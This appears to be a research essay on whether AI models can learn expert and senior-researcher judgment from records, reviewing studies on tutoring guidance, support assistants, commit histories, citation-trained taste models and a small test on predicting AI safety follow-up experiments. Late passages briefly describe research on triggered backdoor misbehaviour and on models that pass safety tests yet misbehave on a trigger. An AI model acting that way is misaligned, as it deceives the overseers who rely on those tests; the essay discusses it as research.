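The other study matters more here because people had to use the guidance. The analysis covered 456 people who had never tutored maths. Each read three worked examples, and all but one group also read guidance. They then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies only for usefulness and caring, and Cho and colleagues subtracted each score from the score for the expert's reply to the same mistake.

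| Guidance the novices read | People | Average gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three-step framework from interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any extracts | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the extracts, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the extracts, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The gap was 0.517 points smaller with the eight steps than with the interview framework. GPT-4o's guidance was better than the experts' own only when the model had the extracts and could choose how many steps to write.

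### Kinder replies, but not clearly more useful ones

The novices improved mostly in caring. On that measure, the gap was 0.82 points smaller with the eight steps than with the interview framework. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be chance. About 60% of the replies from novices who read the eight steps opened with a remark such as "Good try", compared with about 40% when GPT-4o wrote the steps without seeing any extracts.

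The explanation is probably that one of the eight steps was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which anyone can do, whereas the interview framework listed encouragement only as one of many options. Expert tutors could surely have said "start with some praise" if an interviewer had asked, so this looks like what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

There is better evidence that the extracts taught GPT-4o something specific to maths. Cho and colleagues had it write replies using two general tip sheets from American universities and colleges. These replies scored about as well overall as those based on the eight steps, but 0.40 and 0.60 points lower on usefulness. They did not give the tip sheets to novices, so it is unclear whether people would have benefited in the same way.

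The scores are also open to doubt because GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and marked the results. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but only moderately on usefulness (0.54), which is closer to what we'd call judgment. Marking with xAI's Grok gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the marker.

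A more serious problem is that the scores hardly distinguished experts from beginners. Experts beat unguided novices by less than one point out of ten and scored almost the same as unguided GPT-4o. Closing a gap this small is weak evidence that the novices acquired expertise, and nobody measured whether any child learned more.

The experiment also did not test the claim in the paper's title. If the steps explain experts better than experts explain themselves, they should predict what the experts do in new cases, including unusual ones. Cho and colleagues measured how good the replies were, not how closely they matched the experts' choices. They did find that replies based on one to three extracts were unstable and that larger samples gave consistently good results, which they take as evidence that GPT-4o was learning decisions rather than copying a style. I'm not convinced, because a style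 can also take more than three examples to learn.

### Applying the pattern without stating it

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a customer-support assistant that doesn't write rules. Ekelhart and colleagues cite the 15% rise in productivity it produced. Its makers trained a version of GPT on past conversations, labelled by whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered that agent a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore its suggestions and followed about 38% of them.

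Of the 5,172 agents in the data, 1,636 got access to the assistant, at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare them with agents who were still waiting for it or never got it. With the assistant, the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. We'd expect these results if the assistant passes the habits of good agents on to weaker ones, because the best agents would only be shown what they already do.

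Occasional software failures, which stopped the suggestions, gave a rough test of whether agents had learned from them. If agents had merely been copying, their advantage should have disappeared during failures. Soon after adoption, it mostly did. But agents who had used the tool for about three months still finished chats faster during a failure than they had before adoption. Only those who had followed the suggestions closely kept this advantage. The estimates are noisy, the failures were rare and not random, and the only measure was chat length, though shorter chats aren't necessarily better.

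The results for unusual problems are particularly relevant to research. The assistant saved the most time, about 14%, on moderately rare problems, which were common enough for it to have many examples but rare enough that a given agent had seen few. On the rarest tenth of chats, the saving fell to 11%. The assistant was designed to make no suggestion when it had too few examples of a situation.

A newer trial is less encouraging. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly assigned support agents at Alibaba to work with or without an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Agents with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings from customers, but customers came back about the same problem within three days just as often. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because the assistant interrupted their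 way of working.

As with the tutors, the clearest gains were in how people experienced the reply, with little sign that more problems got solved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found only a small, statistically insignificant rise in the share of chats resolved. So a model can pass on good communication habits and help people work faster without necessarily passing on better diagnosis.

The best agents gradually came to follow the assistant's suggestions as often as everyone else did. If they stop working out their own replies, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. A safety group could have the same problem if it trained an assistant on its senior researchers' habits and then had those researchers use it.

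### Research decisions recovered from code

Much research leaves a history of its code, usually in Git, a system that saves each set of changes with a date. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu et al., 2026) used these histories to recover the order in which researchers tried things. The study started with papers from 2022 to 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It kept only the projects with a visible history of work before publication, which left 599, about 4% of the papers.

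An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each project's commits in order and grouped them into research decisions. It discarded 57% of the commits as irrelevant, including formatting changes. The model had to cite the exact lines of code that supported each decision, and a program checked that those lines existed. The model then labelled each decision as a change to the method, an experiment or a test of the method's settings, and noted whether the researchers kept it, replaced it or dropped it.

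The result is 13,271 decisions. The researchers later dropped or replaced nearly a quarter of them, and papers usually leave out these abandoned decisions. In one project about adjusting a trained network with a single parameter, the researchers introduced a formula on 6 September 2024, replaced it four days later, and replaced the new version in late November.

But the records don't contain reasons. Gong and colleagues sensibly instructed the model never to invent intentions or observations, because code shows that a formula changed but not why. The records also omit ideas that the researchers rejected before writing any code, and whole projects that never became a paper. The check on citations can't establish that the researchers themselves would recognise the decisions.

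### Predicting a researcher's next decision

Gong and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 5, study 19 of the projects and write a "skill", which is a page of instructions for predicting what a researcher will do next. Its rules look like this:

- If the project has data but no way of measuring results, predict that the researchers will define one.
- If a new method has one obvious setting to adjust, predict that they will try a range of values.
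- If no rule clearly applies, predict a small extension of whatever they did last.

The instructions also list what nobody can infer so early in a project, including specific numbers, model names, and whether the researchers will stick with the decision.

To test the skill, they showed a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the first one to three decisions from each of 134 other projects and asked it to predict the next one. An AI judge gave each prediction up to two points for concerning the same part of the project as the actual decision and up to two for involving the same kind of action.

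| Help given to the predicting model | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Histories of the two most similar projects | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Skill written from final papers only | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Skill written from histories in scrambled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| Skill written from the real histories | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 |

The skill from the real histories helped the most at every stage, and its advantage over the scrambled version suggests that the order of decisions carries information. Final papers were a poor substitute after the first decision, which supports keeping a record of the process.

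The scores are low, however. To check the judge, Gong and colleagues had a model write deliberate near misses, each about a related but different part of the project and a related but different action. These averaged 2.39, well above the best predictions. Further training on the histories raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 1.03 to 1.51, but that training used the judge's score as its reward.

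The scoring also doesn't account for the details, which is where the senior researcher's judgment lay in the detector example. Suppose the senior researcher decided to add honest mistakes to the test set, and a model predicted that they would add answers on new topics. The prediction could earn full marks because both extend the evaluation data. But if the junior researcher followed it, the detector would probably still score about 96% on the new topics, and the junior researcher would write up the result.

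Predicting what researchers do is also different from knowing what they should do, because a perfect predictor would reproduce the quarter of decisions that researchers later abandoned or replaced. The histories come from whoever wrote the code for a published paper, and that person may have little experience, so the skill describes normal machine learning practice more than good judgment. Gong and colleagues show two examples in which the patterns led GPT-5.6 Sol to suggest finding the faulty component before trying a fix. That is good advice, but they chose the examples as illustrations.

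### What carries over to safety research

The comparison between novices and experts is the part most worth copying. Cho and colleagues' extracts put a beginner's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake side by side, which isolated the differences between them. A safety group could do the same with little effort. When a new result came in, a junior and a senior researcher would each write down what they would check first, without seeing the other's answer. The differences between their answers are what a newcomer needs to learn.

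Getting enough cases is difficult. GPT-4o had 320 extracts, and the support assistant learned from a far larger archive. A senior researcher who starts one or two projects a year would take more than a century to choose 320. Smaller decisions, such as whether to believe a result, might come up weekly, so collecting 320 would take about six years. By then, many would concern AI systems that nobody uses any more. Pooling several researchers' decisions would be faster, but Baig and colleagues' raters often disagreed about proposals, and a model that learned from several researchers at once might produce an average rule that none of them follows.

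The most valuable decisions are also the rarest, because much of what we want from a senior researcher is a reaction to something unusual, such as a model that seems to recognise a test. The support assistant could help with moderately rare problems because thousands of other support agents had already encountered them. The safety field has far fewer people, and some problems will be new to all of them.

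Outcomes also arrive slowly. The support company knew within an hour whether a chat had ended well, so its model could learn from successes and failures. It may be unclear for years whether a safety project was worth doing. Without outcomes, the model learns the researcher's habits but cannot separate the good ones from superstitions. Adding the results of quick checks would help for detectors and similar work, as it does in a decision journal.

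Finally, the record has to contain what the expert saw. A few lines of dialogue gave the tutors nearly everything they needed, but the senior researcher looking at the detector had scrolled through a page of honest answers and remembered two earlier failures. If the record contains only the 96% score and the request for another test, analysis can't recover the cue. Logs from coding agents would show the page of answers but not that the researcher remembered the earlier failures.

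### Twenty cases like the detector

Suppose a group collects twenty such cases over half a year. In each, a junior colleague presented a good result, and the senior researcher either accepted it or asked for a further test. The record includes the slides, the data and any request the researcher made, but not the reasons. A model has to infer the researcher's rule from these records.

With only 20 cases, a feature can match the researcher's choices by chance. Suppose each case has 100 features that might matter, such as the size of the score, the topic, the length of the answers and who presented. An irrelevant feature that is present half the time has about a 2% chance of matching the researcher's choice in at least 15 of the 20 cases, so about two of the 100 would look like good rules by luck. A real cue, such as every honest answer also being true, might appear in only three cases because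 the other projects had different flaws, so a simple count of matches would rank it below the coincidences.

A capable AI model wouldn't rely on counting alone. It has already learned a lot about research, so it would reject an absurd rule, such as one about the day of the week. But the same knowledge would make it favor rules that sound like good research practice, whether or not the researcher follows them. I expect it would mostly produce "look for another difference between the two groups", which is sound but close to the general lesson the junior researcher had already read. It might add a few of the researcher's habits, such as opening the raw data before looking at the score. That would be a useful finding if the logs supported it.

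The group could separate real rules from coincidences by making up new cases. Suppose the model proposes two explanations, that the researcher distrusts very high scores or that they distrust data in which honest and deceptive answers differ in some second way. The twenty cases can't distinguish these explanations if the high scores all came from flawed data. So the group writes one case with a score of 97% and clean data, and another with a score of 80% and an obvious confound. They then ask the researcher what they would do with each. This takes a few minutes and tests both explanations on a choice the researcher has not yet made. The same method works equally well for testing the researcher's own explanation that 96% "looked too high".

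The cases might also help explain why the test was worth a week and not a month, which the researcher couldn't do in the interview. If the record includes how long each proposed test would have taken, the model can compare the longest test the researcher asked for with the shortest one they turned down. If, for results going into a paper, they asked for tests of up to eight days and refused those of twelve days or more, their limit is probably somewhere in between, even if they have never thought of it as a number. The estimate would be rough with only twenty cases, some of them internal notes, and the group would need to have recorded the tests the researcher refused.

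## Whether a model trained on the records acquires the judgment

People can read and dispute a rule that a model has inferred from twenty cases. With more records, a group could instead fine-tune a model to make a researcher's choices directly, and keep consulting it after the researcher leaves. The group would then have little besides the model's behaviour to evaluate it by. The model might have acquired the researcher's judgment, or it might have learned only surface imitation, reproducing the researcher's style, vocabulary or favourite topics without making the choices the researcher would make in new cases.

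### Tests that surface imitation fails

The obvious check is to keep some decisions out of training and ask the model to predict them, though a high match rate doesn't by itself show that the model has acquired the judgment. Suppose a group has 250 decisions in which a senior researcher either accepted a result or asked for another test. It trains a model on 200 of them, and the model matches the researcher on 44 of the other 50. If the researcher asked for another test in 43 of those 50 cases, a program that always asked for one would do almost as well.

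The group therefore needs several tests, which it could apply to the deception detector and similar projects like this:

| Test | What the group does | What a surface copy would do |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | Ask about past decisions that were not in the training data | Score about as well as always asking for another test |
| New topics | Ask about work on a different problem, such as monitoring AI agents | Suggest the checks that suit detectors |
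| Change of period | Train on decisions up to 2025, then ask about 2026 | Look for weaknesses that only older models had |
| Disguise | Rewrite the results in another style and length, without names | Change its choice |
| One changed fact | Make some of the honest answers wrong and leave everything else alone | Keep its choice |
| Real outcomes | Run the checks the model asked for, and some it did not | Find no more flaws than random checks would |

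The disguise and the changed fact work best together. A program that always asked for another test would correctly ignore every disguise but would also miss every changed fact. The group could write 40 pairs of cases, the two cases in each pair differing in one fact that reverses the researcher's choice, and give credit only when the model gets both right. That program would score 0%, and tossing a coin for each case would score about 25%.

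A model's accuracy in predicting a researcher's choices should be compared with the researcher's own consistency and with a close colleague's accuracy, rather than with 100%. The researcher might choose differently when asked again a month later, and the colleague would also predict less well on an unfamiliar topic. Checking the model's choices against real outcomes tests something different, because a model could faithfully copy a researcher who is often wrong.

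### The argument that records cannot carry judgment

A sceptic might say that no amount of training on records could produce a model that passes. Records contain an expert's outputs, such as choices and sentences, but not the thinking behind them, and many different rules would have produced the same outputs. Models tend to learn the easiest of these rules, which may be about wording or topic. The model will then go wrong on new cases where that rule and the expert's give different answers.

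Records consist of outputs, but some contain more than final choices. A decision journal lists the options the researcher rejected, and an interviewer who changes one fact at a time records how the choice depends on each one. Apprentices also have access only to what their mentors do and say. A model doesn't have to think as the researcher does if it makes the same choices in the cases that matter. Missing inputs are a harder problem, because a model can't learn from honest answers that nobody recorded.

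Many rules fit the same outputs, but extra cases eliminate some of them if the rules sometimes disagree. Suppose one rule is to distrust very high scores, another is to distrust data with an obvious confound, and they give different answers in 5% of cases. The chance that 20 records contain no such case is about 36% (0.95²⁰). With 100 records, it is 0.6%. But if the rules never disagree in the group's records, more records of the same kind won't help, and someone has to invent cases on which the rules disagree, as with the twenty detector cases.

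Training often settles on an easy rule, as when Baig and colleagues' models picked up which techniques a particular rater liked. Which rules are easy to learn depends on the data. If every flawed result in the records came from a junior colleague, the model may learn to rate juniors' results as flawed. Once the group removes the names and adds flawed results from senior people, that rule starts producing mistakes and training pushes the model away from it. Which rules are easy also depends on the model's earlier training. A model already trained on thousands of papers about confounds may only need to learn when to apply what it learned from them.

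Some copies will therefore fail on new cases and others won't. A model that has learned a shallow rule will still match the expert whenever the rule gives the expert's answer, which might be most weeks. Its failures would be concentrated in unusual cases, where people most want a senior researcher's opinion. The sceptic has given a good reason to test models on those cases.

### The model of Daniel Dennett

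A sceptic might first cite a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles for *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each question from the model without picking the best ones. Then 425 people tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

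*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), which discusses the results, reports that the 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%. The remaining participants did not do significantly better than guessing, which would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers, and perhaps the experts themselves, had expected the experts to do better.

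The model imitated Dennett's writing remarkably well, and it probably reproduced some of his thinking, since an expert could easily have rejected a fluent answer that contradicted his known views. But the experiment did not test whether the model gave consistent positions. Its four answers to a question could have taken four different positions, each in a plausible Dennett voice. A test for judgment would have to compare those positions with one another and with Dennett's, then change one premise of the question and check whether the model's position changed when Dennett's did. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can now ask him. A group that wants to test a model of a senior researcher should do so while the researcher can still answer the same questions.

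Colleagues who informally check a model's advice and say it sounds just like the researcher are doing what the experts did, and they may be wrong about as often.

### Copying a stronger model

AI developers met a similar problem when they trained weak models on the answers of strong ones. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small open models on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT conversations. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

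Tests with known answers gave very different results. Training on 100,000 ChatGPT answers to general questions did not improve performance on a test of factual knowledge. In one example, the copy explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms in ChatGPT's format, with an overview, a numbered list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. The crowd workers weren't specialists and mostly missed such errors.

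Gudibande and colleagues found that a model improved drastically when trained only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions like those in the test, so copying worked where the examples covered the task. They also found that starting from a larger model helped much more than adding examples. A group with 200 decisions about detectors should therefore expect the model to improve mainly on detectors, and should start from the strongest model it can get.

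Those copies are now outdated. Their base models were tiny by current standards, and developers have since changed the training method. A small model may first copy a large model's worked reasoning and then practise on problems whose answers a program can check. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) measured how much each step contributes on a task close to research judgment. The model reads a research goal and two ideas, and predicts which idea will score higher on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI methods.

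They had GPT-5 write its reasoning for about 2,100 pairs of ideas, kept the 1,369 cases in which it reached the right answer, and trained a small 8-billion-parameter model to copy that reasoning. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea with the pair shown in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. The small model scored 25.3% before this training and 25.5% after.

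Mule and colleagues then rewarded the model for correct predictions, and it reached 69%. A version that received the same kind of reward but had never copied any reasoning reached 73%, but it gradually stopped explaining itself. When penalised for short answers, it repeated a few sentences before giving its choice. Copying seems to have taught the model what an argument looks like, while practice against real results taught it to predict which idea would win. If the same holds for safety research, transcripts of a senior researcher's reasoning will mostly teach a model to sound thoughtful, and records that include outcomes will teach it more of the researcher's judgment.

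### Learning from citations

In most research, outcomes take years to appear, so several groups have tried to teach models taste from other scientists' reactions. The largest attempt, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. Its models, called SciJudge, read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and received a reward for naming the more cited paper.

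The table gives the results for models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. As in the study of benchmark scores, a model had to choose correctly in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%, while a model that always stuck to its choice but had no insight would score 50%.

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs of papers | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
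| Papers published in 2025, after the training data end | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Held-out pairs from all fields, after training on computer science only | 58.1% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media | 70.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 86.3% |

SciJudge did well on most of the tests that a model that had learned only surface patterns should fail. It kept its advantage on newer papers, including papers published after the underlying models came out, which those models can't have read during their original training. To check whether it was recognising famous authors or fashionable subjects, Tong and colleagues also built 541 pairs of papers, each pair by the same computer scientist in the same quarter and subfield, and 245 pairs on very similar topics. Training still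 raised scores on these pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points.

Training transferred only partly to other fields. A 4B model trained on computer science alone gained 9 points on physics papers, compared with 22 points for one also trained on physics. For the 30B version, the gains were 6.5 and 17 points. In both cases, about two-fifths of the gain carried over. This is encouraging for a group that hopes to train on one area of safety and use the model in another, but it also means that most of what the model learned about physics was specific to physics.

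Real decisions are harder than these. In each held-out pair, one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The conference reviews came from the extremes of each year's scores, with a typical gap of about six points on a scale of one to ten. A senior researcher rarely has to choose between an excellent project and a terrible one. Abstracts also report what the research found, whereas someone choosing a project has to decide before there are any findings.

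Tong and colleagues also used the smaller SciJudge to train a model that proposes research ideas. Nobody carried out the ideas, but a panel of three other AI models preferred them to the untrained version's ideas 81.5% of the time. When the training rewards came instead from an ordinary model not trained on the citation data, the figure was 73%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on SciJudge's learned taste.

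### Learning from editors

Editors' decisions match judgment better than citation counts do, because editors decide about a paper before anyone has cited it. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes models trained on such decisions in eight fields, from psychology to public administration. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers. An AI process reduced each article to a short pitch with only its research question and theory. The models learned from a few thousand pitches per field to predict the tier of the journal that published each article.

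Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in each field scored between 55% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). In management, the researchers also gave 120 pitches to people and to leading AI models:

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading AI models without special training | 31.1% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| The same editors, by majority vote | 41.6% |
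| Best fine-tuned model, with 4 billion parameters | 59.2% |

The majority vote leaves out 31 pitches on which the editors tied. Individual editors agreed hardly more often than chance, although they shared a rough sense of which pitches were better. Gong, Li and Zhou conclude that the model extracted what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. If they are right, Collins was too pessimistic about records, at least where a community has left thousands of consistent ones.

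The comparison reflects less badly on the editors than it seems to, because answers were scored by which journal published the idea, not by the idea's quality. An editor who correctly thinks that a top journal published a weak idea is marked wrong. The model had also studied 4,479 examples of what those journals publish, while the editors were only asked to rate the ideas. It seems fairer to say that the model learned to predict where papers are published, perhaps partly from their topics, if the top journals favour certain subjects. Gong, Li and Zhou reply that untrained models would then do well too, but an untrained model may know a journal's prestige without having connected it to the subjects the journal prefers.

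Their attempts to disguise the pitches are more informative. They cut each management pitch to a short statement of the idea, removing much of the theory and most of the language about its contribution. A large fine-tuned model, GPT-4.1, dropped from 55.0% to 49.2%, while a much smaller one dropped from 57.5% to 33.3%, close to guessing. The small model had done slightly better on the ordinary held-out cases, so a group that relied on those cases would have picked the model that depended on the format. The shortened pitches still had the same topics, so this test doesn't settle whether the large model was judging ideas or recognising subjects.

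The models also did worse when their training data was old. One trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from the second half of 2025 onwards, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. It also put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, because competition for those journals had since increased. Models trained on management did poorly in the other seven fields, averaging between 32% and 38%. Leading models without this training averaged about 32%.

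In this study, a model that learned by writing out its reasoning reached only 40.3% in management, well below the models that learned to give only the answer. Direct answers were also a little more accurate in the study of benchmark scores, at 77.1% against 71.4% for the model that produced coherent explanations. This is what we would expect if part of the skill is tacit. But it is a problem for a safety group, because a newcomer can't learn much from a verdict without a reason, and a senior colleague can't check it.

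### Judgment or popularity?

Citations, journal tiers, review scores and online attention all measure how other people received a paper. A model that predicts them well has learned something about the community's taste, which overlaps with judgment because good work tends to be received better. SciJudge was instructed to say which paper has more citations. In a published example, its reasoning covers how lasting the topic is, but also the paper's "citation momentum".

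*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily popularity gets into the definition of taste. AI models have to predict a paper's score, which is a weighted sum of seven measures. Citations count for 29.5%, the journal's prestige for 15.3%, and the number of authors and countries on the team for 10.1%. One example, a 1998 physics paper, scores 79 out of 100 for breaking with earlier work but only 14 for its team, and 46 overall. If a large international team had written the same paper and scored 80 on the team measure, the total would have been 53, even though the science was the same.

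Researchers could test whether a model has learned judgment or only popularity by giving it pairs of papers. In AI safety, for example, they could pair a widely cited 2023 paper whose main result later failed on newer models with a less cited paper, published around the same time, whose result held up. A model that had learned only popularity would prefer the widely cited paper. None of these studies did this, and none changed just one relevant fact in an idea to see whether the model changed its choice.

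The study of benchmark scores comes closest to measuring real outcomes, because its answer key records which method worked better rather than which one people preferred. Mule and colleagues built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, mostly in language processing. After training on the winners, their small model picked the better idea in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 when it reasoned at length. Rewording the winning idea made little difference to the model's accuracy. A version of the model also scored 67.5% on 1,750 pairs built by another team, which is good evidence that it learned something general about which methods work.

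The directly trained model did far worse outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. A model that chose at random but consistently would have scored 50%, so neither result shows much skill. Nearly all the trained models also favoured the more recently published idea when the publication dates were far apart. One version began justifying its choices by saying that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. That version nevertheless had the best scores on both the other team's pairs and the new fields. Newer methods do tend to be better, so this shortcut can raise a model's score for years and still fail on an old idea that deserves another look.

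Another option is to treat the authors' own plans as the standard. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used 19 recent machine-learning papers. Eight models saw a summary of each project and chose between a next step its authors had recommended and a plausible alternative borrowed from a similar paper. Each pair was shown in both orders. Across 80 such choices, the models picked the authors' option in both orders 45.0% to 67.5% of the time. They picked the alternative in both orders 15.0% to 36.2% of the time, often in the same cases, which suggests that models share preferences that differ from the authors'.

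It's hard to say whether those preferences are bad. In a pilot, ten people who saw each pair only once chose the authors' option 61.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The authors' option also resembled the project summary more closely in 64 of the 80 pairs. A program that simply picked the option closer to the summary would have agreed with the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models. So a group can't take a model's high agreement with a researcher's past plans as proof of judgment until it has checked how a simple program does on the same cases.

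### Predicting the hidden experiments in safety papers

None of this work involved the plans of safety researchers. A small test from July 2026 did, although its models had no special training on anyone's records. Claude Opus 4.8 split each of four recent AI safety papers into a main finding and a set of follow-up experiments. Seven models then tried to propose the follow-ups, which were hidden from them, with between 4 and 64 proposals allowed per attempt. Opus judged whether each proposal varied the same thing as a hidden experiment, regardless of the result the proposal predicted.

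| Subject of the paper | Hidden experiments | Found by at least one model | Best single model's average, with 64 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model its intended values midway through training | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Whether models notice text that someone else has inserted into their answers | 12 | 11 | 8.8 |
| Alignment at the earliest stage of training | 9 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Misbehaviour that appears only after a trigger in the prompt | 7 | 2 | 2.0 |

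Results varied more between papers than between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the stronger Claude Fable 5 on all four papers. Five of the hidden experiments in the last paper concerned inoculation prompting, in which trainers tell a model to behave badly during training so that it behaves well without the instruction. The paper found that a model trained this way can pass a normal safety test and still misbehave when it meets a trigger. No model made that connection. When the designers revealed one of the five experiments, the models proposed the most similar one in about a quarter of attempts, but in 35 attempts they never proposed the two least similar.

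This might be the kind of connection that distinguishes a senior researcher, who knows that the field relies on inoculation prompting and would want to know whether it fails. Or it might just reflect what the team happened to be working on. The models' own suggestions were reasonable. One was to test whether someone who hadn't seen the training data could discover the trained model's trigger, which sounds like a useful experiment.

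A budget of 64 proposals also makes the test easier than research, where choosing well means getting the first few right. When the models could make only four proposals for the most predictable paper, GPT-5.5 matched an average of 2.2 of the eight hidden experiments, while the four Claude models each averaged less than one. The scores at four proposals probably measure taste better than those at 64, though their margin of error is wide because each model had only four attempts.

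Another researcher building a similar benchmark pointed out a mistake in the results. The designers had flagged Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised one of the papers, but Haiku came out in October 2025, two months before the paper. They had also flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025. The critic did not think that any model had memorised the papers, and worried more about the small number of papers and whether the prompts had got the best out of the models. The critic also doubted that most papers consist of a main finding and predictable follow-ups, because authors can often justify several directions.

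The designers accepted that they had reported the wrong cutoff dates. They had asked each model whether it recognised the paper, and the two weaker models had probably answered yes wrongly. In a new check, they asked the models to name each paper's authors from its title. No model could name any author of the paper in question. Three models named four of the triggers paper's five authors, which the designers attributed to a well-known earlier paper by much of the same team. The critic replied that it would be better to ask what the models remembered of the contents. The correction does not change the main result. It may improve the count of experiments that the models found, which was seven of nine, because the designers had left out Haiku and Sonnet.

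The largest gap is that no people took the test. Senior and junior safety researchers who had not read the four papers could each propose four experiments per paper. If only the seniors found the link to inoculation prompting, a group would have a concrete piece of judgment to look for in a model. The group could then give the model the same papers before and after training it on the seniors' records.

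## Whether senior researchers' judgment is the right standard

A model trained on senior researchers' records might learn to choose as they do, which is only worth having if they choose well. The case for recording their judgment, and for training AI on it, rests on three premises:

1. Senior researchers can tell good research from bad before anyone has done it.
2. Nobody can find out more cheaply by trying the ideas and looking at the results.
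3. AI systems will need this judgment for some useful period before they surpass it.

The evidence on all three is recent and mostly comes from machine learning in general, although two of the experiments concern safety problems.

### Can experts predict which ideas will work?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from the same conference paper, such as two jailbreaking methods, and asked which had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They recruited 25 natural language processing researchers, who had written an average of about 19 papers each. A different group of five judged the pairs on each of five topics, such as alignment or reasoning, and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

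| Judge | Correct, out of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote did no better than chance. The 60% for the best experts doesn't show that they did better, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores. If five people each tossed coins to judge nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. The experts also made a consistent mistake, often backing a method that didn't work because its ideas were mathematically complex.

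The model, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, was right on 77% of the 1,585 pairs in the full test set. It also picked the winner in 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent about 100 hours each implementing.

This result counts against the first premise, but the test was narrow. With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the experts may have had some skill. They worked from summaries and couldn't run a quick experiment. Both ideas in each pair had already made it into a published paper, so the study didn't test whether experts can spot a hopeless idea, which may be the more valuable ability. The experts had between two and 90 papers each, and Wen and colleagues don't report whether the more experienced ones did better.

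The question was also different from the one in the deception detector example. The senior researcher there suspected that a high score didn't mean what it seemed to mean, rather than predicting which of two detectors would score higher. Someone could be useless at predicting scores but good at recognizing misleading ones, and no published experiment seems to have tested safety researchers on the second skill.

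### When trying an idea is cheap

Predicting which idea will work matters less when an AI system can try hundreds of them. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weaker model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

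In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding, which was still double the human result, but their second-best method made coding performance worse.

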